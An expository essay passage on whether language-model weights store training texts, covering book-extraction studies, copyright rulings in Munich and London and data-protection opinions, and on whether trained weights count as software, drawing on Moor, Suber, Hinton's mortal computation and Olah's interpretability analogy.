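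The study's main count of weights leaves out the embedding table, which contains a list of numbers for every person, place or relation in the data. If the number of entries grows in proportion to the number of facts *N*, the table grows roughly as *N* log *N*. The information in *N* random facts grows at the same rate, because specifying each answer takes about log *N* bits. Counting the table, the bits per weight would then stay roughly constant, so the result does not mean that each weight can hold ever more information.

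### Why most of the training text cannot be there

Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. At four bytes per token, a common rule of thumb for English, that is 60 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights holds 252 billion bits, or 31.5 gigabytes, which is about 1/1,900 of the size of the training text.

This comparison slightly understates the share of the text that the weights could hold, because English is predictable and compresses well. Morris and colleagues put 15 trillion tokens at around 7 terabytes, which is less than half a byte per token and makes sense only if the text is strongly compressed. The weights could hold less than half a per cent of even this compressed text.

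Morris and colleagues measured capacity in models with at most 20 million weights, so applying their figure to a model with 70 billion is a large extrapolation. But the conclusion hardly depends on that figure, because a file cannot hold more information than its size allows. At two bytes per weight, the whole file is 140 gigabytes, which is only 2% of the smaller estimate of the training text.

Capacity limits how much text a model can hold in total, but it doesn't rule out any particular book. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, so even without compression it would use less than a thousandth of one per cent of 31.5 gigabytes.

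### Books that come back out

Getting a model to produce a text does not prove that the text was in its weights. Morris and colleagues point out that people can coerce a model into producing almost any string, most obviously by including it in the prompt. A model may also work out an answer it has never seen, such as the sum of two numbers. A convincing test must limit what the prompt reveals and include texts the model cannot have memorised, for comparison.

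In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers had used for training. For each 100-token passage, they gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this at ten-character intervals through each book.

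The probability of a continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it falls quickly as the continuation gets longer. If the model gives each token in a 50-token continuation a 90% chance, the chance of producing all 50 is about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1%, or one success in a thousand attempts. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall in at least one extracted continuation. The table shows coverage at stricter thresholds for the first *Harry Potter* novel and for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers who sued Meta.

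| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

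At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B covered about 96.3% of *Harry Potter*. But in a random sample from Books3, it had memorised only about 0.6% of passages. Most models had memorised almost nothing of most books.

As controls, Cooper and colleagues used novels published after the Llama models were trained, and Phi 4, a model that Microsoft had not trained on whole copyrighted books. The method extracted only copyright notices and famous quotations. In one of the new novels, no continuation had a probability as high as one in a quadrillion.

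They also tried to recover a whole book by giving Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of *Harry Potter* and letting it continue 50 tokens at a time. Once those words had dropped out of the prompt, the model continued from its own output alone, except that the code added the next chapter heading whenever generation would have stopped. The result was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. The opening words and chapter headings supplied very little of the text, so nearly all of it must have come from the weights.

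How much of a text can be extracted depends on the prompt. Prompts of 50 tokens extracted about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B, and prompts of 800 tokens extracted nearly 80%. The eight-unit memory likewise recovered a pattern only when the cue was close enough to it. Failing to extract a text is therefore weaker evidence about what the weights contain than succeeding.

Morris and colleagues also found that small models trained on enough real text could complete passages from the training set no more often than passages outside it. This need not conflict with the findings above, because the researchers had carefully removed duplicates and were measuring averages. Popular books exist online in many copies and quotations, and Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments show how much repetition matters. A model may therefore retain almost nothing recoverable from a web page that appears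 once, even though it retains nearly all of a famous novel.

### Recitation as a set of directions

A text can thus pass the tests of retention and recovery, but that doesn't show whether it has its own place in the weights. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) traced the difference between reciting text and other abilities to directions, which are patterns of change across a whole table of weights, rather than to particular neurons.

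Curvature measures how sharply the loss bends upwards as the weights move in a given direction. It tends to be high for a single memorised text, since a small change to the weights can spoil an exact recitation, but different texts depend on different directions. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 texts, and another has a curvature of 100 for one poem and 0 for the other 999 texts. Their average curvatures are 1 and 0.1. When curvature is averaged over many texts, general abilities should therefore depend on high-curvature directions and recitation on low-curvature ones.

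Merullo and colleagues tested this on OLMo-2 7B, an open model whose training text is public:

1. They ran about 20 million tokens through the model. For each table of weights *W*, they recorded the incoming activations and the gradients, which measure how the loss responds to changes in the table's outputs.
2. They found the main directions *v*ⱼ in the activations and *u*ᵢ in the gradients, along with the strength of each.
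3. Each pair of directions gives one component of the table, *C*ᵢⱼ*u*ᵢ*v*ⱼᵀ, where *C*ᵢⱼ = *u*ᵢᵀ*Wv*ⱼ. Adding up all the components gives back *W*. The product of the two strengths estimates the component's average curvature.
4. They kept the components with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. They did this to two of the three feed-forward tables in layers 23, 24 and 25.

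The edit reduced the share of a set of memorised passages that the model could continue exactly from 99.9% to 3.4%. For memorised historical quotations, which were not used to design the edit, the share fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The model kept 95–106% of its original scores on logical reasoning and 93–99% on questions where the prompt supplied the relevant text, but 74–86% on factual questions it had to answer from memory and 66–74% on mathematics. In one arithmetic problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

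Facts seem to lie between recitation and reasoning, with rare facts closer to recitation. Accuracy in naming companies' chief executives dropped by 78%, but it barely changed for common relations such as a country's largest city. Merullo and colleagues speculate that mathematics suffers either because the model has memorised sums or because precise calculation needs directions that little else uses.

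An older method, which switches off individual weights after training on examples of memorised text, cut recitation of similar passages to 6%. It left 60% of the quotations intact, so it worked mainly on the kind of text it was trained on. A standard decomposition of the tables found suitable directions without using curvature and did almost as well as the curvature-based method, leaving 3.0% of the passages and 17.5% of the quotations.

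Like the suppression of pattern p1 in the eight-unit memory, the edit changes a great many weights to suppress something that has no separate location. It is less selective, because it weakens recitation in general and cannot target a single book. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have removed the memorised texts completely, and they expect that further training could bring some back.

### Two courts on whether a model is a copy

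In November 2025, two courts reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether a model contains the works used to train it. In one case, in Munich, GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular texts but reflect what they have learned from the training data as a whole.

According to the headnotes of *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), judges can establish that a model has memorised a work by comparing the original with the model's answer to a simple prompt. The memorised work counts as a reproduction because it is physically fixed in the model and people can perceive it indirectly. An exception for text and data mining did not help OpenAI because, according to the law firm CMS, training had taken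 in the song lyrics themselves and not just abstract information about them.

The court therefore reasoned that if a song could be recovered from the model, the model had retained it. It did not require each song to have its own location. Cooper and colleagues' controls support this inference for long, distinctive passages. The inference would be weaker for a short or predictable line, which a model might produce without having memorised it.

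In London, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main claim about training, which had taken place outside the United Kingdom, and argued that the model was itself an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a file of weights, could in principle be an infringing copy. But she held that a model which has never stored or reproduced the works is not one, and that training on the photographs had changed Stable Diffusion's weights without storing the photographs in them.

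Getty had not tried to prove that the weights contained its pictures. It argued that a model could be an infringing copy without containing any of them, as long as making it had involved copying. The High Court therefore did not have to examine the kind of evidence that persuaded the Munich court. Despite their different outcomes, both courts treated storing a work as what makes a model a copy. They disagreed about whether the models before them stored works.

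The English court's reasoning relies on a contrast between learning patterns and storing works. Cooper and colleagues' results show that this contrast isn't always valid, because a learned pattern can be specific enough to yield one particular book. A court would face a different question if a claimant could extract its own pictures from an image generator.

### Appeals and later rulings

Neither decision is final. The case tracker entry *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the German case as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court. Getty's appeal reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026, but the law firm Pinsent Masons expected it to leave some of the wider issues open (*Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*).

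In July 2026 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA again, this time against the music generator Suno. A central question was whether the AI stores the songs, according to Tageblatt's *Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno* (2026). The court found that memorising the six sample songs in the model was itself a reproduction (The Freelance, *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright*, 2026). It compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also lose some detail. Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026) reports that Suno has to pay damages.

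The comparison with an MP3 file is good on one point, since people accept that the file contains a song even though the encoding discards some of the sound. But an MP3 player recovers the song every time, whereas recovering a memorised text from a model may take a particular prompt and several attempts.

The European Union's highest court may settle part of the matter. The Munich judgment on OpenAI refers to a pending Hungarian case, C-250/25, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU court has suggested Google could be liable when its Gemini model gives infringing answers. But a company can be liable for a model's answers even if the weights are not a copy of the text, so a ruling could leave open whether the weights store it.

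### Whether the form of encoding matters

In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) give the fullest argument that a model can contain a copy of a text even if nobody can read it in the weights. They argue that if someone can extract a memorised text from a model, the weights must encode it: "There is nowhere else it could be." American law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed "by any method now known or later developed", and from which people can perceive it, if necessary with a machine. This definition does not require the encoding to be readable or each sentence to have its own place, so a compressed archive is a copy of the books in it even though its bytes look like noise.

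The best reply is that text extracted from a system can come from the user's input rather than from the system. A simple program can turn any sufficiently long number into text. Someone could use it to "extract" any novel, but only by entering a number that carries as much information as the novel, so the program itself is not a copy of anything. If a model produces a passage only after long and carefully chosen prompts, some of the passage may likewise have come from the person who wrote them.

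This is a serious objection to treating all extraction alike, but it doesn't show that models store no works, because the user's contribution can be measured. If a model produces the right 50 tokens once in a thousand attempts, the user needs about 10 bits of knowledge to pick out the correct attempt. For the unseen novel, the odds were worse than one in a quadrillion, which corresponds to at least 50 bits. If the extracted passage would have been as hard to predict without training on it, the weights supplied at least 40 of those bits. For *Harry Potter*, the user supplied only a few words and the chapter headings.

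A further reply is that memorisation and copyright are separate legal questions, as the title of *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) suggests. One can hold this position and accept all the measurements. A model can memorise text that nobody owns, and storing a protected text may still be lawful. Cooper and colleagues themselves note that a model could contain a copy and still qualify as fair use, the American exception for certain unlicensed uses. They add that American courts had so far been unreceptive to the claim that models are derivative works of the books they learned from.

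### Whether a model contains personal data

European data protection authorities have faced the same question about personal data rather than books. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask an organisation to correct or erase personal data about them. Whether this right extends to a model's weights depends on whether the weights contain such data.

In July 2024 the Hamburg data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that language models do not contain personal data. Training breaks text into tokens and keeps only mathematical relationships between them, and in the authority's view neither the tokens nor the relationships refer to an identifiable person. It concluded that storing a language model is not processing personal data, and that people can exercise their data protection rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not over the model itself.

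The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a different view in its Opinion 28/2024 that December. It said that information about people may remain in the weights in mathematical form, so regulators have to judge each model separately. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining such data through ordinary queries, is insignificant. Regulators must consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

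Hamburg's argument about tokens would apply equally to a medical record, where no single letter identifies the patient but the whole record does. The authority was right that a model's output is not conclusive evidence of what it stores, since a chatbot may guess a plausible birthday or invent one. The Board's test handles this better because it depends on what people can actually recover, although the result varies with whose data is at issue. A model may well have memorised the birthday of a head of state that appears on thousands of pages, but the address of someone mentioned once on a club's website probably can't be extracted from it.

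## What separates software from hardware

The third step of the five-step argument requires software to be separable from the machine that runs it, and the fourth concludes that a trained network has no separable software layer. Yet a network's weights seem to be software, since a file of them can contain most of a novel and an engineer can copy it from one data centre to another in an afternoon. Whether the fourth step follows depends on what makes something software.

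In everyday use, software is the instructions a computer executes, and hardware is the device that executes them. FOLDOC's *software*, an entry in an online dictionary of computing, draws the same distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* questions the common further claim that hardware is physical and software abstract, because programs can be physical too. People once identified them with sequences of lever pulls.

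### Who can change it

In 1978 the philosopher James Moor proposed a different dividing line, based on what a given person can change. As Rapaport explains in *Philosophy of Computer Science*, Moor defines a program as a set of instructions that a computer can follow to perform some activity, if necessary after a mechanical translation. For a given person and computer, software is any program that runs on the computer and contains instructions the person can change. The rest of the computer is hardware.

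One person's software can therefore be another person's hardware. Rapaport gives the example of a Java program, which is software for the programmer who wrote it but hardware for someone who does not know Java or cannot access the file. Wiring, although made of metal, is software for a technician who can change it to make the machine do something else. An engineer writing in 1953 described a dishwasher whose sequence of washing, rinsing and drying was built into its wiring. On Moor's definition, that sequence is hardware for nearly every owner but software for the few who can rewire the machine.

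If weights count as a program, they are software for the company that trains a model and hardware for someone who uses it through a website. If the company then publishes the weights, they become software for anyone with the skill to retrain the model, although the numbers have not changed. This is a sensible starting point for questions about control, but it sounds odd as an account of what weights are. Moor accepted the oddity because he thought the distinction was useful in practice but did not mark a deep difference between two kinds of thing.

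### Software as pattern

In *What is Software?*, Suber (1988) described a disk whose magnetic cells each point north or south. Black and white counters in a rack of pigeonholes could carry the same pattern, so Suber identified the program with the pattern rather than with the magnetism. A machine can run a pattern only if it can read the pattern's physical form and the pattern follows the conventions of a language the machine responds to.

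Suber then argued that these conditions exclude nothing, so hardware "is also software, but only because everything is." Any pattern can take a suitable physical form, and for any finite pattern, however random, someone could devise a language and a machine that would make it do something interesting. The arrangement of trees in the Yukon is therefore software in principle.

Rapaport asks how a machine could execute a text that contains no instructions, such as a textbook chapter. A machine designed to suit a particular pattern may also supply all the information in the output itself. An engineer could build one that prints *Hamlet* when it scans the trees in the Yukon and *Macbeth* when it scans those in Siberia, but the plays would be in the machine, not the trees. Model weights differ because the code that runs them supplies none of the model's knowledge.

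Suber gives two reasons why people call software soft. It is easy to alter, and it needs no particular physical form, because someone can lift its pattern out of one material and put it into another. Suber calls this second property liftability. Even a steel bracket has a liftable shape. A baker could reproduce it in rye bread, but the bread would not hold up a shelf, so a pattern can be lifted without keeping its function.

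Later philosophers disagreed about what kind of thing software is. Timothy Colburn called it a "concrete abstraction", with a text that describes what should happen and circuits in which it happens. Nurbay Irmak holds that software is an abstract artifact, though an unusual one because it exists in time. Steinhart rejects all such views in *The Existence of Software*, arguing that a computer virus is physical and a document on a hard drive has a location.

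This dispute matters less for neural networks than one might expect. When data centres in Ohio and Ireland run the same model, Irmak could say there is one abstract thing with two physical copies, and Steinhart could say there are two physical things with the same pattern. Both can agree that the second data centre got everything it needed from a file.

### Four criteria and four cases

These accounts suggest four criteria for software. People can copy it to other machines and change it without rebuilding the machine. The machine reads it as instructions, and people can tell it apart from the data it works on. A word processor meets all four criteria, but other cases are less clear.

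| | Copied to other machines | Changed without rebuilding | Read as instructions | Told apart from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word processor | yes | yes | yes | yes, while it runs |
| Firmware | yes | sometimes | yes | yes, while it runs |
| Settings of a configurable chip | yes, normally | yes | doubtful | yes |
| Weights of a language model | yes | yes | doubtful | depends on what reads them |

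Firmware is a program held in a chip that keeps its contents without power. Some firmware can be updated, while other firmware can be changed only by replacing the chip. Suber described firmware as "hardware that is software". A configurable chip contains many small cells, and a file of settings determines what each cell does and which cells connect. An engineer can turn the same chip into a different circuit by loading a different file.

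The settings of a configured chip have already arranged its circuit, so no part of the chip reads them one after another and carries them out. Rapaport draws a similar distinction between behaving in accordance with a rule and following it. A machine built for one task behaves in accordance with its design, as a planet does with the laws of motion, whereas a general-purpose computer reads the instructions in its memory and follows them.

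The processor running a language model also follows instructions, such as to add, fetch or stop, but these are in the code, not the weights. The weights are numbers that the processor multiplies, so on a strict reading they do not meet the third criterion. On that reading, the settings of a configurable chip do not meet it either, even though engineers write, test and update them much as they do other software.

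The fourth criterion is unreliable even for ordinary programs. Suber imagines two editing programs on one disk, each able to alter or delete the other. Whichever one is running is software at that moment, and the other is data. A pattern's position determines which it is, so it can switch from one to the other without changing. The weights are data for the code that loads them, but a Python script is also data for its interpreter and still counts as software. In relation to a user's question, the weights are in the controlling position, because the same question gets a different answer with different weights.

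People can also copy and edit a photograph, so meeting the first two criteria is not enough to make something software. Unlike a photograph, the weights also determine how the machine turns inputs into outputs. That is enough to make them a software layer in the sense relevant to the fourth step: a description of what a machine does that people can copy to other hardware, or change there, without rebuilding that hardware. This leaves open whether the description is also a program, and if so which one.

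### Why digital weights can be copied exactly

Digital machines can make exact copies because they ignore small physical differences. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, defines a digit as a discrete state of one of finitely many types that a system can reliably tell apart. Suppose a memory cell holds a 1 whenever its voltage is above 0.5 volts. Cells at 0.93 and 1.04 volts then both hold a 1, and a circuit that copies either cell writes a 1 without copying the difference in voltage. If the voltage itself were the stored number, each successive copy would add another small error.

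*The Bit (and Three Other Abstractions) Define the Borderline* places the border between hardware and software at abstractions such as the bit. Hardware implements the bit, so the bit connects the physical device to the symbols people use to write programs.

A copy is useful only if the second machine does the same thing with the numbers. Processors achieve this through an instruction set, a fixed list of operations that every processor of a given type can carry out. Two processors may differ in size, speed and layout as long as both perform the listed operations. Chips may still round slightly differently when they add a long list of numbers, but a trained model doesn't normally depend on how a particular chip rounds.

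Hinton stresses in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that this lets digital systems learn much faster. Thousands of identical copies of a model can each study different data and then average the changes to their weights, which people cannot do with their synapses. If a weight starts at 0.50 in two copies, and training raises it by 0.20 in one and lowers it by 0.10 in the other, both can adopt 0.55 and benefit from what each has seen.

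*AIs are not people* (Belrose, 2026) uses the same fact to argue that AI can never be conscious, because people can copy and reset an AI, while an organism cannot "restore from backup". The conclusion is controversial, but the premise is true of current models.

### What analogue hardware saves

To make exact copying possible, digital hardware needs precise manufacturing and, in Hinton's words, "high energy". Ororbia and Friston (2023), in *Mortal Computation*, attribute much of this energy use to moving data. Transferring data between a processor and memory on a separate chip uses nearly 100 times as much power as doing arithmetic on those data, and a neural network has to fetch a great many weights.

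Physics also sets a minimum on the energy needed to erase information, but it is tiny. By Landauer's principle, which Ororbia and Friston cite, erasing one bit takes at least *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Erasing all the weights of a 140-gigabyte model would therefore take at least three billionths of a joule, while lifting an apple by a metre takes about one joule. Nearly all the energy that present computers use is due to their engineering rather than to this limit.

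An analogue device can compute a weighted sum, the central operation of a neural network, with very little machinery. A voltage represents each activation, and the conductance of a component, which measures how easily current flows through it, represents each weight. The current through the component is the voltage times the conductance. For example, 0.2 volts across a conductance of 3 millisiemens produces a current of 0.6 milliamperes, and 0.1 volts across 4 millisiemens produces 0.4. If the two currents meet on one wire, that wire carries the weighted sum, 1.0 milliampere. The device multiplies and adds without converting anything to digits or moving the weights.

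The drawback is that no two analogue components are quite the same. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains that hardware becomes more efficient when it computes with its own physics instead of imitating the computation digitally, but that manufacturing variations then inevitably affect the results.

### Why the learned weights die with the device

Hinton proposes accepting these variations and letting learning take advantage of them. This requires a learning procedure that works without an accurate model of the network's hardware. In the simplest such procedure, the device changes one setting slightly, checks whether its answers improve, and keeps the change if they do, without having to measure what the change did physically.

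In a hypothetical example, a unit has two inputs, both equal to 1, and should respond if its sum is positive. Each connection multiplies its setting by a factor that varies between components because of manufacturing differences. The factors, which nobody has measured, are 1.2 and 0.8 on device A and 0.9 and 1.1 on device B.

1. Device A learns the settings 2.5 and −2.5. Their real effects are 2.5 × 1.2 = 3.0 and −2.5 × 0.8 = −2.0, so the sum is 1.0 and the unit responds, as it should.
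2. An engineer reads the two settings from device A and copies them perfectly to device B.
3. The effects on device B are 2.5 × 0.9 = 2.25 and −2.5 × 1.1 = −2.75. The sum is −0.5, and the unit no longer responds.

The settings on device A were right only in combination with that device's factors. If device A breaks, the engineer may still have a complete list of its settings, but they won't produce the same results on a device with different factors. Hinton called this "mortal" computation in 2022, because it dies with the hardware. By the same standard, the weights of an ordinary language model are immortal, since they survive as long as someone keeps a copy and a machine that can run it.

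What a mortal device has learned can still outlive it if a younger device learns to imitate its outputs, but Hinton describes this kind of education as "slow and painful". Averaging changes to settings across devices would not help, because a change of 0.20 has different effects on different devices. Analogue systems also lack a good equivalent of backpropagation, which Hinton thinks scales much better than any procedure yet found for analogue hardware. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) proposes one of the candidate procedures for such hardware, a method that intertwines learning with use.

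### How strong the tie is

Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, calls a computation immortal if it consists of reference computations, such as the operations in an instruction set, which a system carries out in some order while passing results from one to another. Any other computation is mortal. Kleiner classifies all present AI as immortal because it consists of programs that people translate into such operations.

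Read literally, the definition is too broad. It requires only that some class of reference computations exists, so one could call whatever device A does a reference computation and conclude that device A is immortal. Kleiner evidently means reference computations that a whole class of hardware implements, as every processor of one type implements the same instruction set. With that condition added, the definition distinguishes device A from a language model, as intended.

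Kleiner also describes two readings of Hinton. On the first, a mortal computation is an ordinary step-by-step computation whose details no outside programmer fully knows. On the second, it goes beyond some limits of ordinary computation. Kleiner considers both readings open, but also assumes that people can write every ordinary computation as a program and that every program is immortal. These assumptions rule out an ordinary computation that is mortal, so Kleiner's main argument, which is about consciousness, needs the second reading.

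The weaker reading is enough for the two invented devices. An engineer who measured all four factors could change the settings on device B to 3.33 and −1.82, and the unit would respond correctly again. Mortality in this sense depends on how hard it is to measure a device. Measuring two connections is trivial, but measuring billions, each with its own irregular response and perhaps some unintended influence on its neighbours, may be hopeless in practice.

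Suber took the same view of brains in 1988. He thought neural patterns were surely liftable, and that only their extraordinary complexity had prevented anyone from lifting them. If Hinton is right, though, a copyist would need to record how each connection behaves, as well as which neurons connect and how strongly. Otherwise the copy might not work, like the bracket made of bread.

### Memory inside the processor

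Ororbia and Friston treat mortality as part of a larger programme for building AI. They want systems that, like organisms, must sustain themselves and owe much of their intelligence to that need. They accept that engineers could no longer copy programs between machines, but argue that the savings in energy and manufacturing would be worth it. In the hardware they describe, a grid of components stores the weights and computes with them in the same place.

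This proposal combines keeping weights near the circuits that use them with tying the weights to one device, but the first does not require the second. A chip could store digital weights right beside its circuits, saving most of the energy used to move them, and still let an engineer copy the weights to another chip. The network is mortal, or tied to one device, because it relies on imprecise components whose peculiarities nobody has measured.

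Sejnowski and Rosenberg remark that memory and processing are closely intertwined in neural networks. This supports the fourth step less than it first appeared to, because people could still copy the weights in such a chip, even though the weights would be thoroughly intertwined with processing.

Piccinini, comparing nervous systems with computers, distinguishes three kinds of digital computing system. A hardwired circuit performs fixed operations, and changing them means rewiring it, as programmers of some early computers did by plugging in cables. A plastic circuit changes its own organisation over time. A program-controlled system has processors that carry out instructions from a memory. Piccinini says that the brain's circuits are plastic and that it has no programmer to rewire it. He also says that evidence from neuroscience counts against the idea that thinking consists of executing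 stored digital programs.

A language model belongs to two of these categories at once. The simulated network is plastic during training, because its connections change. But the machine that simulates it is program-controlled, and its physical circuits are the same after training as before. Anyone can move the network by copying the numbers that describe it to another machine with the same instruction set. A brain does not run on a separate machine in this way. Observations about how brains mix memory with processing may well be true of the simulated network, but they do not show that the model lacks a software layer.

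### A circuit that depended on its chip

Adrian Thompson described a famous physical example of such dependence in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996). He wanted a configurable chip to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone by outputting a high voltage for one and a low voltage for the other. He had a program search for the circuit rather than designing it himself. The program started with random settings for a block of 100 cells, tested each candidate on the real chip, and bred new candidates from the better ones with occasional random changes. The circuits had no clock signal. Designers normally use a clock to keep the parts of a digital circuit in step, which also hides small differences in how fast they respond.

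After thousands of generations, the chip could do the task. To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held cells at a constant value and checked whether the circuit still worked. Many were unnecessary, but a few mattered even though no chain of connections led from them to the output. Thompson suggested that they affected the other cells indirectly, perhaps through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling between neighbouring parts.

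He then loaded the same settings into a different part of the chip. The circuit performed less well there, but further evolution in the new place restored its performance. The file of settings was digital, so the copy was perfect, as it was when the engineer copied the settings from device A to device B. The behaviour did not fully carry over because some of it depended on physical properties of the original cells that the file did not describe.

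A design for a configurable chip usually works on every chip of that type, because a human designer relies only on what the manufacturer guarantees for all of them. Thompson's procedure rewarded any settings that worked on the particular cells it was using. If it had tested each candidate on several chips, it would have favoured settings that did not depend on the quirks of one. The same hardware can therefore support a portable design or a partly mortal one, depending on how someone arrives at the settings.

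### Weights fixed in silicon

The reverse case is a chip that nobody can reprogram but anyone with the plans and a factory can duplicate. The blog post *Hardware Is Like the Brain, and Software Is Like Our Thoughts, Right?* (2012) points out that engineers could build Microsoft Word entirely in hardware. The hardware version would do the same things as the program but cost more to make, and fixing a bug would mean swapping components. In 2026 the chip company Taalas did this with language models by building the weights into the silicon.

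Such a chip fails the second criterion, since changing a built-in weight means manufacturing a new chip. By Moor's definition, those weights are hardware for anyone who owns the chip. But an ordinary processor could load the same weights from a file. The manufacturer can build them into a million chips, and if all the chips are destroyed, the model can still run from the file on a conventional computer.

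Hinton's analogue network has the opposite combination. It changes whenever it learns, but nobody can directly copy what it has learned. The network is therefore alterable but not liftable, while a model fixed in silicon is the reverse, so a system can have one of Suber's two kinds of softness without the other. Someone who asks only whether a system is "hard-wired" will miss this difference, which determines whether the knowledge survives an accident.

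### Distributed is not the same as tied to a device

Whether a network's knowledge is local or distributed doesn't determine whether that knowledge works on other devices. All four combinations are possible, so the fourth step can't establish that a network has no software layer from the way it represents what it has learned.

| | Works on other devices | Tied to one device |
|---|---|---|
| **Local** | A customer database, with one record per customer | A table of corrections for one particular thermometer |
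| **Distributed** | A language model on digital chips | An analogue network that has adapted to its own components |

The thermometer may read 0.3 degrees too high at 20 degrees and 0.1 too low at 40. Each correction is stored in one place, on its own line in the table. Anyone can copy the table, but it is useless for a different thermometer. By contrast, the language model's knowledge is distributed, yet the copy in Ireland answers just as the one in Ohio does.

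Distributed storage can even make knowledge easier to move to imperfect hardware. Suppose an engineer builds the eight-unit memory from cheap parts, so that each weight of 2 or −2 may be off by up to 20% and each weight of zero may be anywhere between −0.3 and 0.3. When the network is in p1 or p2, every unit receives three contributions of size 2 that push it in the right direction, and four of zero. In the worst case, the three contributions total 4.8 instead of 6, and the other four subtract 1.2. That leaves a push of 3.6 in the right direction, so both patterns remain stable on every device within these limits, even though all 28 connections carry traces of both.

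Those weights came from a rule that ignored the peculiarities of individual devices. If a learning procedure had instead tuned them to one set of faulty parts, as in the example of devices A and B, the memory might have failed on the next set. The storage would be distributed in both cases, so whether the knowledge can move depends on how much it relies on unrecorded physical details that differ between devices.

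The third step can therefore stand, at least if "stored" can be used loosely enough to cover a program in a compressed archive. The fourth step still does not follow, because a language model on digital chips is both distributed and separable from the machine that runs it. A version of the fourth step might hold for a large analogue network of the kind Hinton describes, but the reason would be that its components have not been measured. The same would be true of a device that stored each fact in a single component, if its components were equally idiosyncratic and unmeasured.

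## Which program a trained network can be said to run

An engineer can copy a language model without knowing how it answers questions. A company can also copy an old payroll program whose source code has been lost, but that program still carries out a procedure its programmers had in mind. Nobody chose a procedure for a trained network's weights to carry out, so it is unclear whether there is a fact about which algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, the network follows.

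People who ask which program a trained network runs usually want a description that would distinguish a network that plays chess from one that writes poems. The short code that runs the network is not such a description, because the same code could run either one.

### Marr's three levels

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr argued that understanding an information-processing system means describing it at three levels. The computational level covers what the system works out and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents the information and what steps it takes. The implementation level covers the physical machinery that carries out those steps.

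Marr illustrated his three levels with a cash register. At the computational level, it adds up prices. At the algorithmic level, it may hold the prices as decimal digits and add them column by column from the right, or it may use binary. At the implementation level, the digits may be positions of cogwheels or voltages in a chip. The levels are only loosely connected, since cogwheels and chips can both carry out the decimal method.

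A network's developers know a lot about its top and bottom levels. They chose the task and the measure of error, and they can list every weight and every operation the processor performs. They did not choose the algorithm at the level between them, and they may not know what it is.

### Weights as a compiled binary

Programmers write source code in a language people can read, and a compiler translates it into a binary, a long series of numbers that the processor executes. Engineers who have only the binary can often work out what the program does, a process called reverse engineering. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Chris Olah proposed reverse engineering neural networks in the same way, and matched the parts of the two cases as follows.

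| Ordinary program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Binary | Weights |
| Processor or interpreter that runs it | Architecture: the arrangement of layers and fixed functions |
| Contents of memory while the program runs | Activations |
| Variable, or a location in memory | Neuron, or a direction in the activations |
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |

On this comparison, a file can look meaningless and still contain a program that people can understand. The comparison also suggests how people might understand a system with so many possible inputs. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens, so nobody could list what a language model does with each. Nobody could do that for an operating system either, but Olah points out that programmers can still understand programs because code describes a program's behaviour far more briefly than a list of its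 outputs would. The weights are also a finite description, although a large model may have hundreds of billions of them.

The comparison with reverse-engineering ordinary software fails most clearly over source code. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah explains that training turns an objective directly into weights, with nothing like source code in between. An interpretability researcher may therefore be writing the first readable version of the program rather than recovering something that once existed, as someone who reverse-engineers a payroll program does.

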